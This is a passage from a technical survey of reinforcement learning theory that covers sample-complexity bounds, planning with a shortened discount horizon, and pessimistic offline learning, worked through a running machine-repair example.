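| Zurek and Chen, 2024, no discounting | SAD/ε² | nothing |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* | SAH²/ε² | nothing |
| Zurek and Chen, 2025 | SAH/ε² | nothing |
| *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, with discounting | SAH/ε² | H |
| *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, no discounting | SAD/ε² | nothing |

All these results assume a generative model, and learning from a fixed dataset raises further problems of coverage. An agent that learns while acting has no generative model to sample from, and it can lose more reward if it doesn't know the span. Its regret is the reward it misses over T steps compared with the best average reward. The main term, of order √(HSAT), is the same whether or not the agent knows the span. But Zamir and colleagues prove that the remaining terms can be of order HS²A if the agent knows the span,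 whereas no algorithm can bring them below order H²SA without that knowledge. When the span is long, an agent that doesn't know it therefore loses more reward early in learning.

### Tasks of fixed length

Many tasks end after a known number of steps. From here on, H is that number and no longer a bound on the span. The value of a policy is its expected total undiscounted reward, so it lies between 0 and H.

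In a fixed-length task, the best action depends on how many steps are left. If the machine's owner has to hand it back after H steps, repairing a worn machine is worthwhile only if at least seven steps remain. Otherwise, the owner does better to run it. A deterministic policy therefore specifies an action for every state at every step, and there are A^(SH) such policies instead of A^S.

The dynamics may also depend on time, so that each step h has its own transition probabilities P_h(s′ | s, a). For example, repairs might succeed more often in summer than in winter. The agent must then learn SAH distributions instead of SA, and it cannot use samples from one step to learn about another. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that means 4,000 distributions instead of 400.

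If the dynamics are fixed, SAH³/ε² samples in total are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the discounted bound, with the task length H in place of the effective horizon. Sidford and colleagues proved the upper bound for tolerances up to 1 with their variance-reduced method, and derived a matching lower bound from the discounted one.

### H³ or H⁴ with time-dependent dynamics?

For certainty equivalence with time-dependent dynamics, Li and colleagues give a total sample size of order H⁴ and call it minimax optimal. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* gives a bound with H³ and calls it minimax optimal when δ is small. Both papers count single draws of a next state and draw equally often from every combination of state, action and step, but their bounds depend differently on δ.

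Li and colleagues prove that cH³ ln(HSA/δ)/ε² draws per combination of state, action and step are enough, for some constant c. There are SAH combinations, so the total is of order SAH⁴ ln(HSA/δ)/ε². They attribute the fourth factor of H to the dynamics changing from step to step. Since each step has its own samples, Jamieson's independence argument from earlier applies, and the method doesn't need to change the rewards randomly.

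With the whole-return argument described earlier, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues need 2H² ln(S·A^(SH)/δ)/ε² draws per combination, which comes to a total of

2SAH³ × (ln(S/δ) + SH ln A)/ε².

Only the term with δ grows as H³. The number of policies contributes another term, which grows as H⁴ and has an extra factor of S. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 279,000 draws per combination, and the term with δ accounts for 1,520 of them.

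| | Li and colleagues | Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of δ and ε | any δ, ε up to H | any δ, ε up to H |
| Power of H in the total for ordinary δ | 4 | 4 |
| Power of H in the total for δ far below A^(−SH) | 4 | 3 |
| Small gap guaranteed from | every step | the first step |

In this example, A^(−SH) is about 10⁻⁶⁰², so the cubic rate doesn't matter in practice. If we ignore constants, the second bound is smaller than the first when δ is below about 10⁻⁶³.

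The cubic term reflects how errors combine for a single policy. Samples for different steps are independent, so for a policy chosen in advance, their errors partly cancel over the task, and estimating its value takes on the order of H²/ε² draws per combination. The planner reduces this cancellation because at each step it tends to pick an action whose estimated value is too high. When δ is extremely small, the main requirement is to rule out a very unlikely error in the value of one policy, which takes only H² ln(1/δ)/ε² draws per combination.

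The two upper bounds are therefore compatible, but H⁴ cannot be optimal for every δ, since fewer samples are enough when δ is tiny. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² samples when H exceeds 200 and ε is below 1. The environments in that proof have fixed dynamics, so the lower bound applies whether or not the agent knows that the dynamics are fixed.

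## Planning with a shorter horizon than the one that counts

An agent with an undiscounted task can plan with a discount factor suited to the amount of data it has. If the task already has a discount factor, the agent can likewise solve the estimated model with a smaller one. This sometimes gives a better policy than planning with the task's own factor, even when both policies are evaluated with that factor.

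Planning with a shorter horizon involves two discount factors. The evaluation factor γ is part of the task and determines what a policy is worth. The planning factor β, which is at most γ, is a setting of the planner. The evaluation horizon is 1/(1−γ), and the planning horizon is 1/(1−β). The value gap is the difference between the optimal and learned policies' values under γ, so β affects it only through the policy the agent chooses.

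A lower planning factor biases the owner of a worn machine against repairs. With β = 0.9, the owner repairs the machine if the estimated success rate is above 1/9, and with β = 0.8 only if it is above 1/4. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the owner makes ten trial repairs. If the true rate is 0.05, running the machine is better, and the owner wrongly repairs it 8.6% of the time with β = 0.9 but only 1.2% of the time with β = 0.8. If the true rate is 0.2, repairing is better, and the owner wrongly runs the machine 38% of the time with β = 0.9 and 68% of the time with β = 0.8. With unlimited trials, an owner who plans with β = 0.8 would always make this second mistake. A shorter horizon can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the long-term benefits it leaves out are mostly errors in the model or real.

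### Which policies can be optimal

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the advantage of a short horizon as protection against overfitting, which in supervised learning means fitting accidents of the data. An agent overfits less if it has fewer policies to choose from. For given rewards, let Π_β be the set of deterministic policies that are optimal with planning factor β under at least one conceivable set of transition probabilities. They prove three facts about it:

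- With β = 0, the set contains a single policy, provided no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
- Raising β never removes a policy from the set.
- With β close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S policies, unless the agent can earn the highest reward in every state.

The proof of the second fact uses a slower version of the environment. Suppose π is optimal with factor β under transition probabilities P, and let β′ be a larger factor. In the slower environment, the agent stays where it is with probability (1−β/β′)/(1−β) at each step, and otherwise moves according to P. For β = 0.5 and β′ = 0.9, the probability of staying is 8/9. The agent then collects the reward of its current state several times on average before it moves, and the expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 8/9) = 5 times the single reward. By the time it moves, the accumulated discount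 averages 0.5, as in the original environment. Every policy is therefore worth five times as much in the slower environment with β′ as in the original with β, so the ranking of policies stays the same and π is still optimal.

For the third fact, take almost any policy and let its actions lead to the state with the highest reward, while all other actions lead to some state with a lower one. The agent stays in whichever of the two it reaches. If β is large enough, the lasting difference in reward outweighs any immediate one, so the policy is optimal. (The policy has to take the best immediate action in those two states, hence the exponent S−2.)

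This construction also shows how soon the set becomes large as the planning horizon grows. If the best rewards in the two states differ by Δ, choosing the better state gains Δβ/(1−β) later and gives up at most 1 now. The gain exceeds the loss whenever the planning horizon is above 1 + 1/Δ. With Δ = 0.5 in the running example, at least 4^98 policies can be optimal once the planning horizon exceeds 3. The natural logarithm of the count is then at least 135.9, and it rises to at most 138.6 at the full horizon of 10.

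Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured a much slower increase. They fixed the rewards of environments with 10 states and 2 actions, drew random transition probabilities, and counted the distinct optimal policies until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new one. Their fitted curve, 11e^β − 10, rises from 1 at β = 0 to about 20 at β = 0.99. The construction above shows that at least 2^8 = 256 policies can be optimal at β = 0.99 for almost any rewards. The sampled count is lower because it reflects typical environments, while the theorem also covers extreme ones that random draws almost never produce.

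### Short-sightedness against estimation error

Let N_β be the number of policies in Π_β. If the rewards are known and the agent has n samples per state-action pair, Jiang and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1−δ,

value gap ≤ (γ−β)/((1−γ)(1−β)) + (2/(1−β)²) × √(ln(2SA·N_β/δ)/(2n)).

The first term bounds the loss from planning with the shorter horizon and falls to zero as β approaches γ. The second term bounds the loss from estimation error. It grows with β and shrinks as n increases. The proof has three steps.

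1. Rewards are never negative, so the learned policy is worth at least as much with γ as with β. Replacing its γ-value with its β-value can only make the gap look larger.
2. The rest is the sum of two differences. One is the difference between the values of π⋆ with γ and with β. Rewards are at most 1, so it is at most the sum of γ^t − β^t over all steps t, which is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−β).
3. The other is the difference between the β-values of π⋆ and the learned policy. It is at most the value gap of an ordinary task with discount factor β. The policy guarantee from earlier bounds this gap, with N_β in place of A^S, because the true and the estimated model each have an optimal policy in Π_β.

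Step 2 makes the first term easy to interpret, because (γ−β)/((1−γ)(1−β)) equals the evaluation horizon minus the planning horizon. Planning 5 steps ahead in a task with a horizon of 10 reduces the value by at most 5.

Let H be the evaluation horizon and h the planning horizon. With the policy count held fixed at N, the bound becomes

H − h + Ch², where C = √(2 ln(2SA·N/δ)/n).

Its minimum is at h = 1/(2C), if this lies between 1 and H. The best planning horizon therefore doubles whenever the amount of data quadruples, as in the average-reward setting. The table applies the formula to the running example, with N equal to the total number of policies, 4^100.

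| Samples per pair | Planning horizon with the lowest bound | Bound at that horizon | Bound at the full horizon of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 24.4 |
| 20,000 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| 50,000 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| 119,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.97 million | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the minimum, Ch² equals h/2, so the lowest bound is H − h/2. When a shorter horizon minimises the bound, h is less than H, so the bound still allows a loss of more than H/2, half the maximum value. Meeting the running example's target of 1 requires so much data that shortening the horizon no longer improves the guarantee.

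A sharper estimate of the second term would not help. If that term grows as h^p, minimizing the bound over h gives H − h(1 − 1/p), which exceeds H/p whenever h is below H. The cubic sample complexity from the variance-based analysis corresponds to p = 1.5, which raises this lower limit from half the maximum value to two thirds. The problem is the first term, which treats all reward beyond the planning horizon as lost, although a short-sighted policy usually continues to earn reward there.

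Overfitting also contributes less to the bound than the theorem suggests. In the running example, shortening the planning horizon from 10 to 5 divides the second term by four through the factor 1/(1−β)², because errors add up over fewer steps. If Δ is at least 0.5, the smaller number of policies reduces the term by at most another 1%.

A second theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers unknown rewards and replaces the policy count with the empirical Rademacher complexity. To compute this number for one state-action pair, attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of its n samples. Then find the policy for which the signed values of r + βV^π(s′) have the highest average, and average the result over all choices of signs. A high value means that some policy's value function can match pure noise. The bound is

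value gap ≤ H − h + 2h × (2R + 3h√(ln(4SA/δ)/(2n))),

where R is the largest complexity of any pair. Jiang and colleagues do not prove that R grows with β, but it did so steadily on average over 10,000 random environments. If R is proportional to h, the bound again has the form H − h + Ch², and the same limit of H/2 applies.

### Experiments with random environments

The evidence that shorter horizons help comes from experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. Each action could lead to 5 randomly chosen states with random probabilities, and mean rewards were uniform between 0 and 1. For each environment, they created 1,000 datasets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, with ten random actions per trajectory. They solved the model estimated from each dataset with eleven planning factors from 0 to 0.99 and computed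 the resulting loss, averaged over states rather than taken at the worst one.

The loss was U-shaped in β, with its minimum well below 0.99. The best β rose with the amount of data but on average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to planning about two or three steps ahead in a task with a horizon of 100. Dataset size and the best β were positively correlated in almost every environment, so the trend was not just a product of averaging.

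A related test, with 2 to 20 samples per pair and known rewards, compared each policy's value in the estimated model with its value in the true model, using γ = 0.99 for both. As β increased, the estimated value kept rising, while the true value rose and then fell. The same pattern appears in supervised learning when a model becomes too flexible for its data.

The measured losses are far below the bound. Fifty trajectories provide an average of 25 samples per pair, and with that many samples the bound is above 99 for every planning factor, where the maximum value is 100. The average losses that Jiang and colleagues plot are at most 5. Arumugam and colleagues, who replicated the experiment, found that the U-shape is much more robust in real losses than in the bound. They report that the bound is lowest at β = 0 below about 50,000 samples and at β = γ above about 900,000. The second figure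 roughly agrees with the formula, but the first does not. With 50,000 samples per pair and δ = 0.05, the bound is 99 at β = 0 and 87 at β = 0.96, and the minimum moves to β = 0 only below about 100 samples. The bound therefore explains why the best horizon grows with the data, but not how much a shorter horizon reduces the loss.

Jiang and colleagues observed the same effect in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot has to find valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. The version they used was too large to solve exactly. The planner had a correct simulator, so its error came from limited computation rather than limited data. It chose each action by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

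### Discounting as regularisation

Errors in a value function, like errors in a model, can make it better to plan with a lower discount factor. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) studied Tetris, where a cleared line counts the same whenever it happens, so the natural discount factor is 1. Their planner approximated the value of a board from a few standard features. It cleared about 4,000 lines per game with a discount factor β of 1, and just over 20,000 with β between 0.84 and 0.88.

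Petrik and Scherrer's bound has the same first term as Jiang and colleagues' bound, and a second term of 2βe/(1−β)³, where e is the approximation error at each iteration as a fraction of the largest possible value. For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the bound is lowest at β ≈ 0.77, where it still allows a loss of 6.9 out of a possible 10. They conclude that such bounds are too loose to explain the improvement. For a version of blackjack with a discount factor of 0.999, they calculate that the standard bound may be 1,000 times too high.

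They offer another explanation, based on how rarely rewards arrive. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors occur at every step. If a reward of 1 arrives every fifth step, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the value of the reward stream by about 1, compared with 5 if it arrives at every step. When rewards are infrequent, the lower factor therefore removes much of the accumulated error with little loss of value. This argument requires rewards to keep coming, so it fails if the only reward is far away.

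In supervised learning, regularisation means adding a penalty that favours simpler models. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower discount factor is exactly such a penalty in temporal-difference learning. This method does without a model and moves the estimate V(s) by a small multiple of r + βV(s′) − V(s) after each observed step. Multiplying this expression by γ/β and rearranging gives

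[(γ/β)r + γV(s′) − V(s)] − ((γ−β)/β)V(s).

The bracket is the ordinary update for the full factor γ, with rewards scaled up by γ/β. The last term is the one a penalty of λV(s)² would add, with λ = (γ−β)/(2β). Planning with β = 0.9 instead of γ = 0.99 therefore amounts to a penalty with λ = 0.05 on the squared values, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero.

The penalty applies once per visit, so it affects rarely visited states the least, although their estimates are the least reliable. In experiments on a 4 × 4 grid, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly through the state space. L2 regularisation, the usual penalty on squared parameters, worked about as well. In one test the agent alternated between collecting eight short trajectories and improving its policy.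 Its loss, summed over the 16 states, was 58 without regularisation, 52 with the best lower discount factor, 50 with the best L2 penalty and 47 with both.

A lower planning factor has a similar weakness when the agent solves an estimated model. Lowering the factor from γ to β gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ and mixing every estimated next-state distribution with a uniform one, with a weight of 1 − β/γ on the uniform part. The policies match because the uniform part adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state. For γ = 0.9 and β = 0.8 the weight is 1/9, which is like adding one imaginary sample for every eight real ones. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises this because pairs with more data get more imaginary samples, although they need less correction. When data are uneven, it recommends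 a prior that adds the same number of imaginary samples to every pair.

Lowering β is also just one way to restrain a planner. Arumugam and colleagues derive a general bound for any restricted set of policies. The value gap is at most the loss of the best policy in the set, plus twice the largest error in the value of any policy in the set. They tested two other restrictions:

- The planner assumes that the agent will take a random action with some fixed probability. A plan that must survive random actions cannot depend on fine details of the model. On the random environments, the losses were almost a mirror image of those for β, with the best probability falling as data increased. For γ = 0.9, planning with a probability of 0.1 costs at most 5.3 when the model is exact.
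- The planner uses a smaller neural network as its policy. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with a model learned from 40,000 episodes. Performance in the model kept improving as the network grew from 1 to 2,000 hidden units. In the real environment it declined after about 250.

### When a short horizon costs little

The difference between the two horizons is a worst case, and an environment's structure can make the real cost of short-sightedness far smaller. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model and bound this cost with two quantities. The value variation κ is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states, computed with β. The action variation measures how much the choice of action changes the next-state probabilities. It is an L1 distance, and d denotes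 half of it, the largest share of probability that a different action can move. The loss from planning with β is then at most

κd(γ−β) / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−d))).

For the machine with a true repair rate of 0.2, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.8, a healthy machine is worth 5 and a worn one 2.5, so κ is 2.5. Choosing repair over running shifts the next-state probabilities by 0.2, so d is 0.2. The bound is 1.79 and the actual loss is 1.43, whereas the difference between the horizons is 5. The bound equals that difference when κ and d take their largest possible values, 1/(1−β) and 1.

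If d is 0, actions don't influence the next state, and an agent can plan with β = 0 at no loss. The random environments in the experiments are close to this case. Each action can lead to five randomly chosen states out of ten, so a bad choice has few lasting effects, and planning two or three steps ahead accounts for most of them.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, refine the formula by measuring the action variation only in states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies differ. Their reference point is the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. For the machine it is 5/6, so planning with 0.85 instead of 0.9 loses nothing if the model is exact. They also bound the loss from estimation using κ and how much the learned policy's actions differ in effect from the right ones. The combined bound is tighter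 than Jiang and colleagues' when the model is fairly accurate or β is close to 1.

Lefebvre and Durand's main argument concerns agents that cannot fully observe the state. Such an agent has to treat several states alike, and averaging over them can only reduce the action variation. The value variation usually falls too, but it can rise at high discount factors if the agent's policy is poor in the underlying states. They drew 10,000 random environments with ten states each and found that the Blackwell factor tended to fall as they merged the states into fewer observations. With a single observation, the agent always faces the same choice, and β = 0 is optimal.

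They also trained agents on Cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the largest factor, 0.98, was best. With moderate noise, a smaller factor could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. They trained only ten agents per setting on a single task, so this is weak evidence that real problems with poor sensors call for short horizons.

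### When a short horizon is disastrous

In other environments, planning with a slightly shorter horizon loses most of the value, even with a perfect model. *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems* (Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) describes a three-state example, with rewards scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. From the middle state, a safe action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.2 per step forever. Another action gives no reward at first, but each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever.

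With γ = 0.99, the patient action is worth 83.2 and the safe one 19.8. A planner prefers the patient action only if β is above 0.789, so it loses nothing at β = 0.80 but loses 63.4 at β = 0.78, about three quarters of the patient action's value. More data can't reduce this loss, because the model is already exact.

Such tasks are also hard for a long-horizon planner that approximates values. Lehnert and colleagues show that if the agent can travel between all states within D steps on average, the values of two actions in the same state differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ^(D+1) of the maximum value. For γ = 0.99 and D = 20, that is 19%. With approximation errors of this size, the planner may be unable to tell good actions from bad ones. Low discount factors also give poor results with approximate values. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*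 (2019) attributes this to differences between actions being much larger in some states than in others. Its method learns the logarithm of the values, which makes these differences more similar in size across states.

A planner with a low discount factor may never reach its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) considers six positions in a row with the goal at one end. The five steps from the far end to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the far end costs 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4 and staying has a discounted cost of 10, so the planner stays forever and its undiscounted cost is infinite. With a factor of 0.95, the discounted costs are 13.1 and 20, so the planner goes to the goal.

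A longer planning horizon can also increase the loss. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a deterministic example in which the left branch of a fork is best for very small and very large discount factors, and the right branch is best for those in between. If the evaluation discount factor is very large, an agent that raises β from a small value to a medium one switches from the optimal left branch to the suboptimal right branch.

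### Choosing the planning factor

The two-term bound is too loose to set β, so the agent has to compare several values. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The agent divides its data into three parts, estimates a model from two of them, and computes a policy for each candidate β. It then evaluates these policies with the full factor γ in a model estimated from the third part, repeats this with each part in turn, and picks the β with the highest average. In their tests on 10,000 random environments, none of the fixed factors 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 did well at every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best of them at each.

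Cross-validation is slightly biased here because a policy's value is not a linear function of the estimated probabilities, although those are correct on average. If the owner of the machine makes ten validation repairs at a true rate of 0.2, the estimated value of repairing averages 5.64, while the true value is 6.43. The value of running is exactly 5 in every sample, so a small validation set biases the comparison toward the short-sighted policy. The bias shrinks quickly with more data.

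If the agent can try its policies in the real environment, it can search over β, which Petrik and Scherrer note is practical because β is a single number in a limited range. Amit and colleagues recommend a separate search for each environment and amount of data, since the best value varied a lot in their experiments with simulated robots. With 200,000 steps of experience it was often around 0.99, the usual default, but for a four-legged robot with 100,000 steps it was 0.8. Results from neural world models are similarly sensitive to planning depth. *HaM-World* (2026) reports its best results at 6 to 14 steps. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning with a horizon shorter than the distance to the goal ranked an expert's actions below random ones on one task.

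An agent that keeps collecting data should raise β as its model improves. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and starts each new model from what it learned in earlier ones. With five samples per state-action pair in each task, the best planning factor rose from below 0.5 at first to above 0.7 after 15 tasks. One of the paper's schedules lets the planning horizon grow as the fifth root of the effective amount of data, so ten times as much data lengthens it by a factor of about 1.6. This is much slower growth than the square root in the two-term bound. In the paper's tests, this schedule and another derived from the paper's own bound led to smaller losses than planning with the full evaluation factor from the start.

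## Data that cover some actions better than others

The guarantees so far assume n samples of every state-action pair. Real data rarely cover actions so evenly, because people mostly repeat what already works.

Suppose the owner must repair a worn machine by one of two methods. The old method succeeds with probability 0.2, and the owner has records of 10,000 attempts. The new method succeeds with probability 0.1, and the owner has tried it twice. The probability that at least one of those two attempts succeeded is 0.19. In that case, the estimated success rate is at least 0.5 for the new method and very close to 0.2 for the old one, so the certainty-equivalent policy uses the new method. The estimated value of a worn machine is then at least 8.18. Its true value is 4.74 under the new method and 6.43 under the old one, so the value gap is 1.69.

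More records of the old method don't help. Even after ten million recorded attempts, the owner picks the worse method 19% of the time. The highest estimate overstates its action's value for the reason given earlier, and here the least tested action is the most likely to have the highest estimate.

Bounds based on the smallest count also fail. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to both success rates with δ = 0.05, puts the old method's estimate within 0.015 of the truth and the new method's within 1.05, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In the running example, suppose 399 of the 400 pairs have 1.27 million samples each and the last pair has two. With n = 2, the transition guarantee limits the value gap to 796, although no gap can exceed 10. The bound is this loose even if the optimal policy never uses the last pair.

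### Coverage of all policies and of one policy

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that some applications need it because their environments include people, such as patients, students or customers. These environments are hard to simulate accurately, and an agent that experiments on real people may harm them, but logs of normal operations already exist.

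We can measure how well a dataset covers a policy by comparing how often the policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. For a given distribution of starting states, let d^π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of visits that policy π makes to the pair (s, a), multiplied by 1−γ so that the values add up to 1 over all pairs. Let d^b(s, a) be the probability that a sample in the dataset comes from that pair. The ratio d^π/d^b is large for pairs that the policy visits often but the dataset rarely contains.

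- The all-policy coverage coefficient is the largest ratio over all pairs and all policies.
- The single-policy coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio for the optimal policy alone, with 0/0 counted as 0.

Much of the literature calls these numbers concentrability coefficients. Neither can be less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1.

Suppose that a machine is run while healthy in 90% of its records, run while worn in 9%, and repaired while worn in 1%. The table gives the ratios for the optimal policy, assuming that the machine starts worn, γ is 0.9, the only repair method succeeds with probability 0.2, and a healthy machine never wears out.

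| Pair | Share of the data | Share of the optimal policy's visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy, run | 0.90 | 0.643 | 0.71 |
| worn, run | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| worn, repair | 0.01 | 0.357 | 35.7 |
| healthy, repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient C is 35.7. The all-policy coefficient is infinite because some policies repair healthy machines and the records contain no such repairs. Their absence does not make it harder to find the best policy.

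Covering all policies is a demanding condition. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that in Go, almost every state-action pair is reachable by some policy. A dataset spread evenly over all pairs would satisfy the condition, but its coverage coefficient would grow with the number of states. Early analyses of offline learning nevertheless assumed such coverage. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers moved to single-policy coverage around 2021.

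Both coefficients concern state-action pairs rather than whole sequences of actions, which are much harder to cover. An agent can also evaluate a policy without a model, by importance sampling. This method multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the data-collecting policy. The average of these weighted returns is correct in expectation, but it can vary widely when few trajectories match the new policy. In Jiang and Xie's example, there is a single state with two actions, and the data-collecting policy picks each action half the time. Only one trajectory in 2^24, about 17 million, agrees with a given deterministic policy for 24 steps, so nearly all weights are zero and a few are enormous. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon. An estimated model avoids it because it needs only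 enough samples of each action, in any order.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Certainty equivalence can perform poorly even when the data cover the optimal policy well. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, observed with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The dataset contains N−1 samples of the better action and one of the worse, so C is barely above 1. The worse action's single sample exceeds the better action's average often enough that the expected loss is at least 0.075, however large N is.

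The remedy, called pessimism, is to rank actions by a lower limit on their value instead of by the estimate. In the example with two repair methods, the lower limit on the success rate is 0.185 for the old method. For the new method it is 0, because even two successes in two attempts give 1 − 1.05, which is negative. The owner therefore keeps the old method. If 12 of 24 attempts with the new method had succeeded, its lower limit would be 0.198 and the owner would switch.

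For a whole environment, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the samples N(s, a) of each pair and forms the estimated model as usual.
2. It gives each pair a penalty b(s, a) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the effect of the model's error at that pair. A Hoeffding-style penalty has the form (γ/(1−γ))√(L/(2N(s, a))), where L depends on how many value functions the penalty has to cover.
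3. It runs value iteration with the penalty subtracted at every pair and negative results replaced by zero.
4. In each state it follows the action with the highest penalised value.

Let W(s, a) be the penalised action values that result, and let W(s) be the highest of them in state s. They satisfy

W(s, a) = max{r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) W(s′) − b(s, a), 0}.

If L is S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ), as in the transition guarantee, the penalty covers the error for every value function, including the data-dependent W. In the running example, the penalty is 56.3/√N(s, a), which is 0.05 for a pair with 1.27 million samples. For a pair with fewer than 40 samples, the penalty is above 9, the most that future rewards can be worth, so the planner's estimate for that pair is at most its immediate reward.

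The following chain of inequalities bounds the value gap.

1. The penalty is at least the error, so replacing P̂ with P and dropping the penalty cannot lower the result: W(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′). This also holds where W(s, a) was set to zero, since the right-hand side is never negative.
2. For the action that π̂ takes, the left-hand side is W(s). Applying the inequality again to each W(s′), and so on, turns the right-hand side into the true discounted rewards of π̂. Hence W(s) ≤ V^π̂(s).
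3. W(s) is the highest penalised value in s, so it is at least W(s, a) for a = π⋆(s). Replacing P̂ with P now costs at most a second penalty: W(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) − 2b(s, a).
4. Subtracting this from the Bellman equation for V⋆ gives V⋆(s) − W(s) ≤ 2b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)[V⋆(s′) − W(s′)]. Repeating the inequality at each later state adds up the penalties along the path of π⋆.
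5. By step 2, V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s) is at most V⋆(s) − W(s).

The result, for an agent that starts from the given distribution, is

average of V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × Σ d⋆(s) b(s, π⋆(s)),

where the sum runs over all states and d⋆(s) is the optimal policy's share of visits to s. Penalties at other actions don't appear, however large they are. In terms of the earlier three brackets, subtracting the penalty ensures that the planner never overestimates the policy it chooses. What remains is how much it underestimates the optimal policy, and that depends only on the data where the optimal policy goes.

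In the running example, the bound reaches 1 when each of the 100 pairs (s, π⋆(s)) has 1.27 million samples. The transition guarantee requires the same number per pair, but here the other 300 pairs need no samples, so the total falls from 507 million to 127 million.

### The minimax rate for fixed data

To express the bound in terms of C, suppose the dataset has N samples in total. A pair on the optimal policy's path has about N × d^b samples, which is at least N × d⋆/C. If the penalty is k/√N(s, a) for some number k, the weighted sum of penalties is at most k√(C/N) times the sum of √d⋆(s) over all states. The shares d⋆(s) add to 1, so the sum of their square roots is at most √S. The gap is therefore at most (2k/(1−γ))√(SC/N), and the required number of samples is proportional to S·C. With the penalty above, the running example requires 127 million × C samples if the counts are close to their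 expected values.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a pessimistic planner achieves a gap of at most ε with a total of

S·C/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to constants and logarithms. The rate holds for every tolerance up to 1/(1−γ), and the agent doesn't need to know C. Earlier analyses with Hoeffding-style penalties had the fifth power of the effective horizon instead of the third.

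One of the two extra factors comes from the penalty. Li and colleagues use a variance-based penalty, which is roughly

√(L × variance of W(s′)/N(s, a)) + L/((1−γ)N(s, a)), with L now a logarithm.

The earlier results for certainty equivalence used variances only in their proofs. Here the planner needs the variance of W to run, so it computes it from the sampled next states. An argument like the earlier one based on the law of total variance shows that the variances along the optimal policy's path average on the order of 1/(1−γ), while Hoeffding's inequality allows for 1/(1−γ)² at every step.

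The other factor comes from reusing data. The penalised values depend on the samples. One earlier analysis avoided this dependence by using a fresh part of the dataset for each sweep of value iteration, but the number of sweeps is proportional to the effective horizon, so each sweep had only a fraction of the data. Li and colleagues use all the data in every sweep and handle the dependence with an argument similar to the one that makes a single state absorbing.

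For each result that Li and colleagues compare, the table gives the power of the effective horizon when the tolerance ε is small, and the largest ε for which the result has the optimal rate.

| Method | Builds a model | Power of 1/(1−γ) | Largest ε with the optimal rate | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Hoeffding penalty | yes | 5 | none | none |
| Q-learning, Hoeffding penalty | no | 5 | none | none |
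| Q-learning with variance reduction | no | 3 | 1−γ | 0.1 |
| Value iteration, variance-based penalty | yes | 3 | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |

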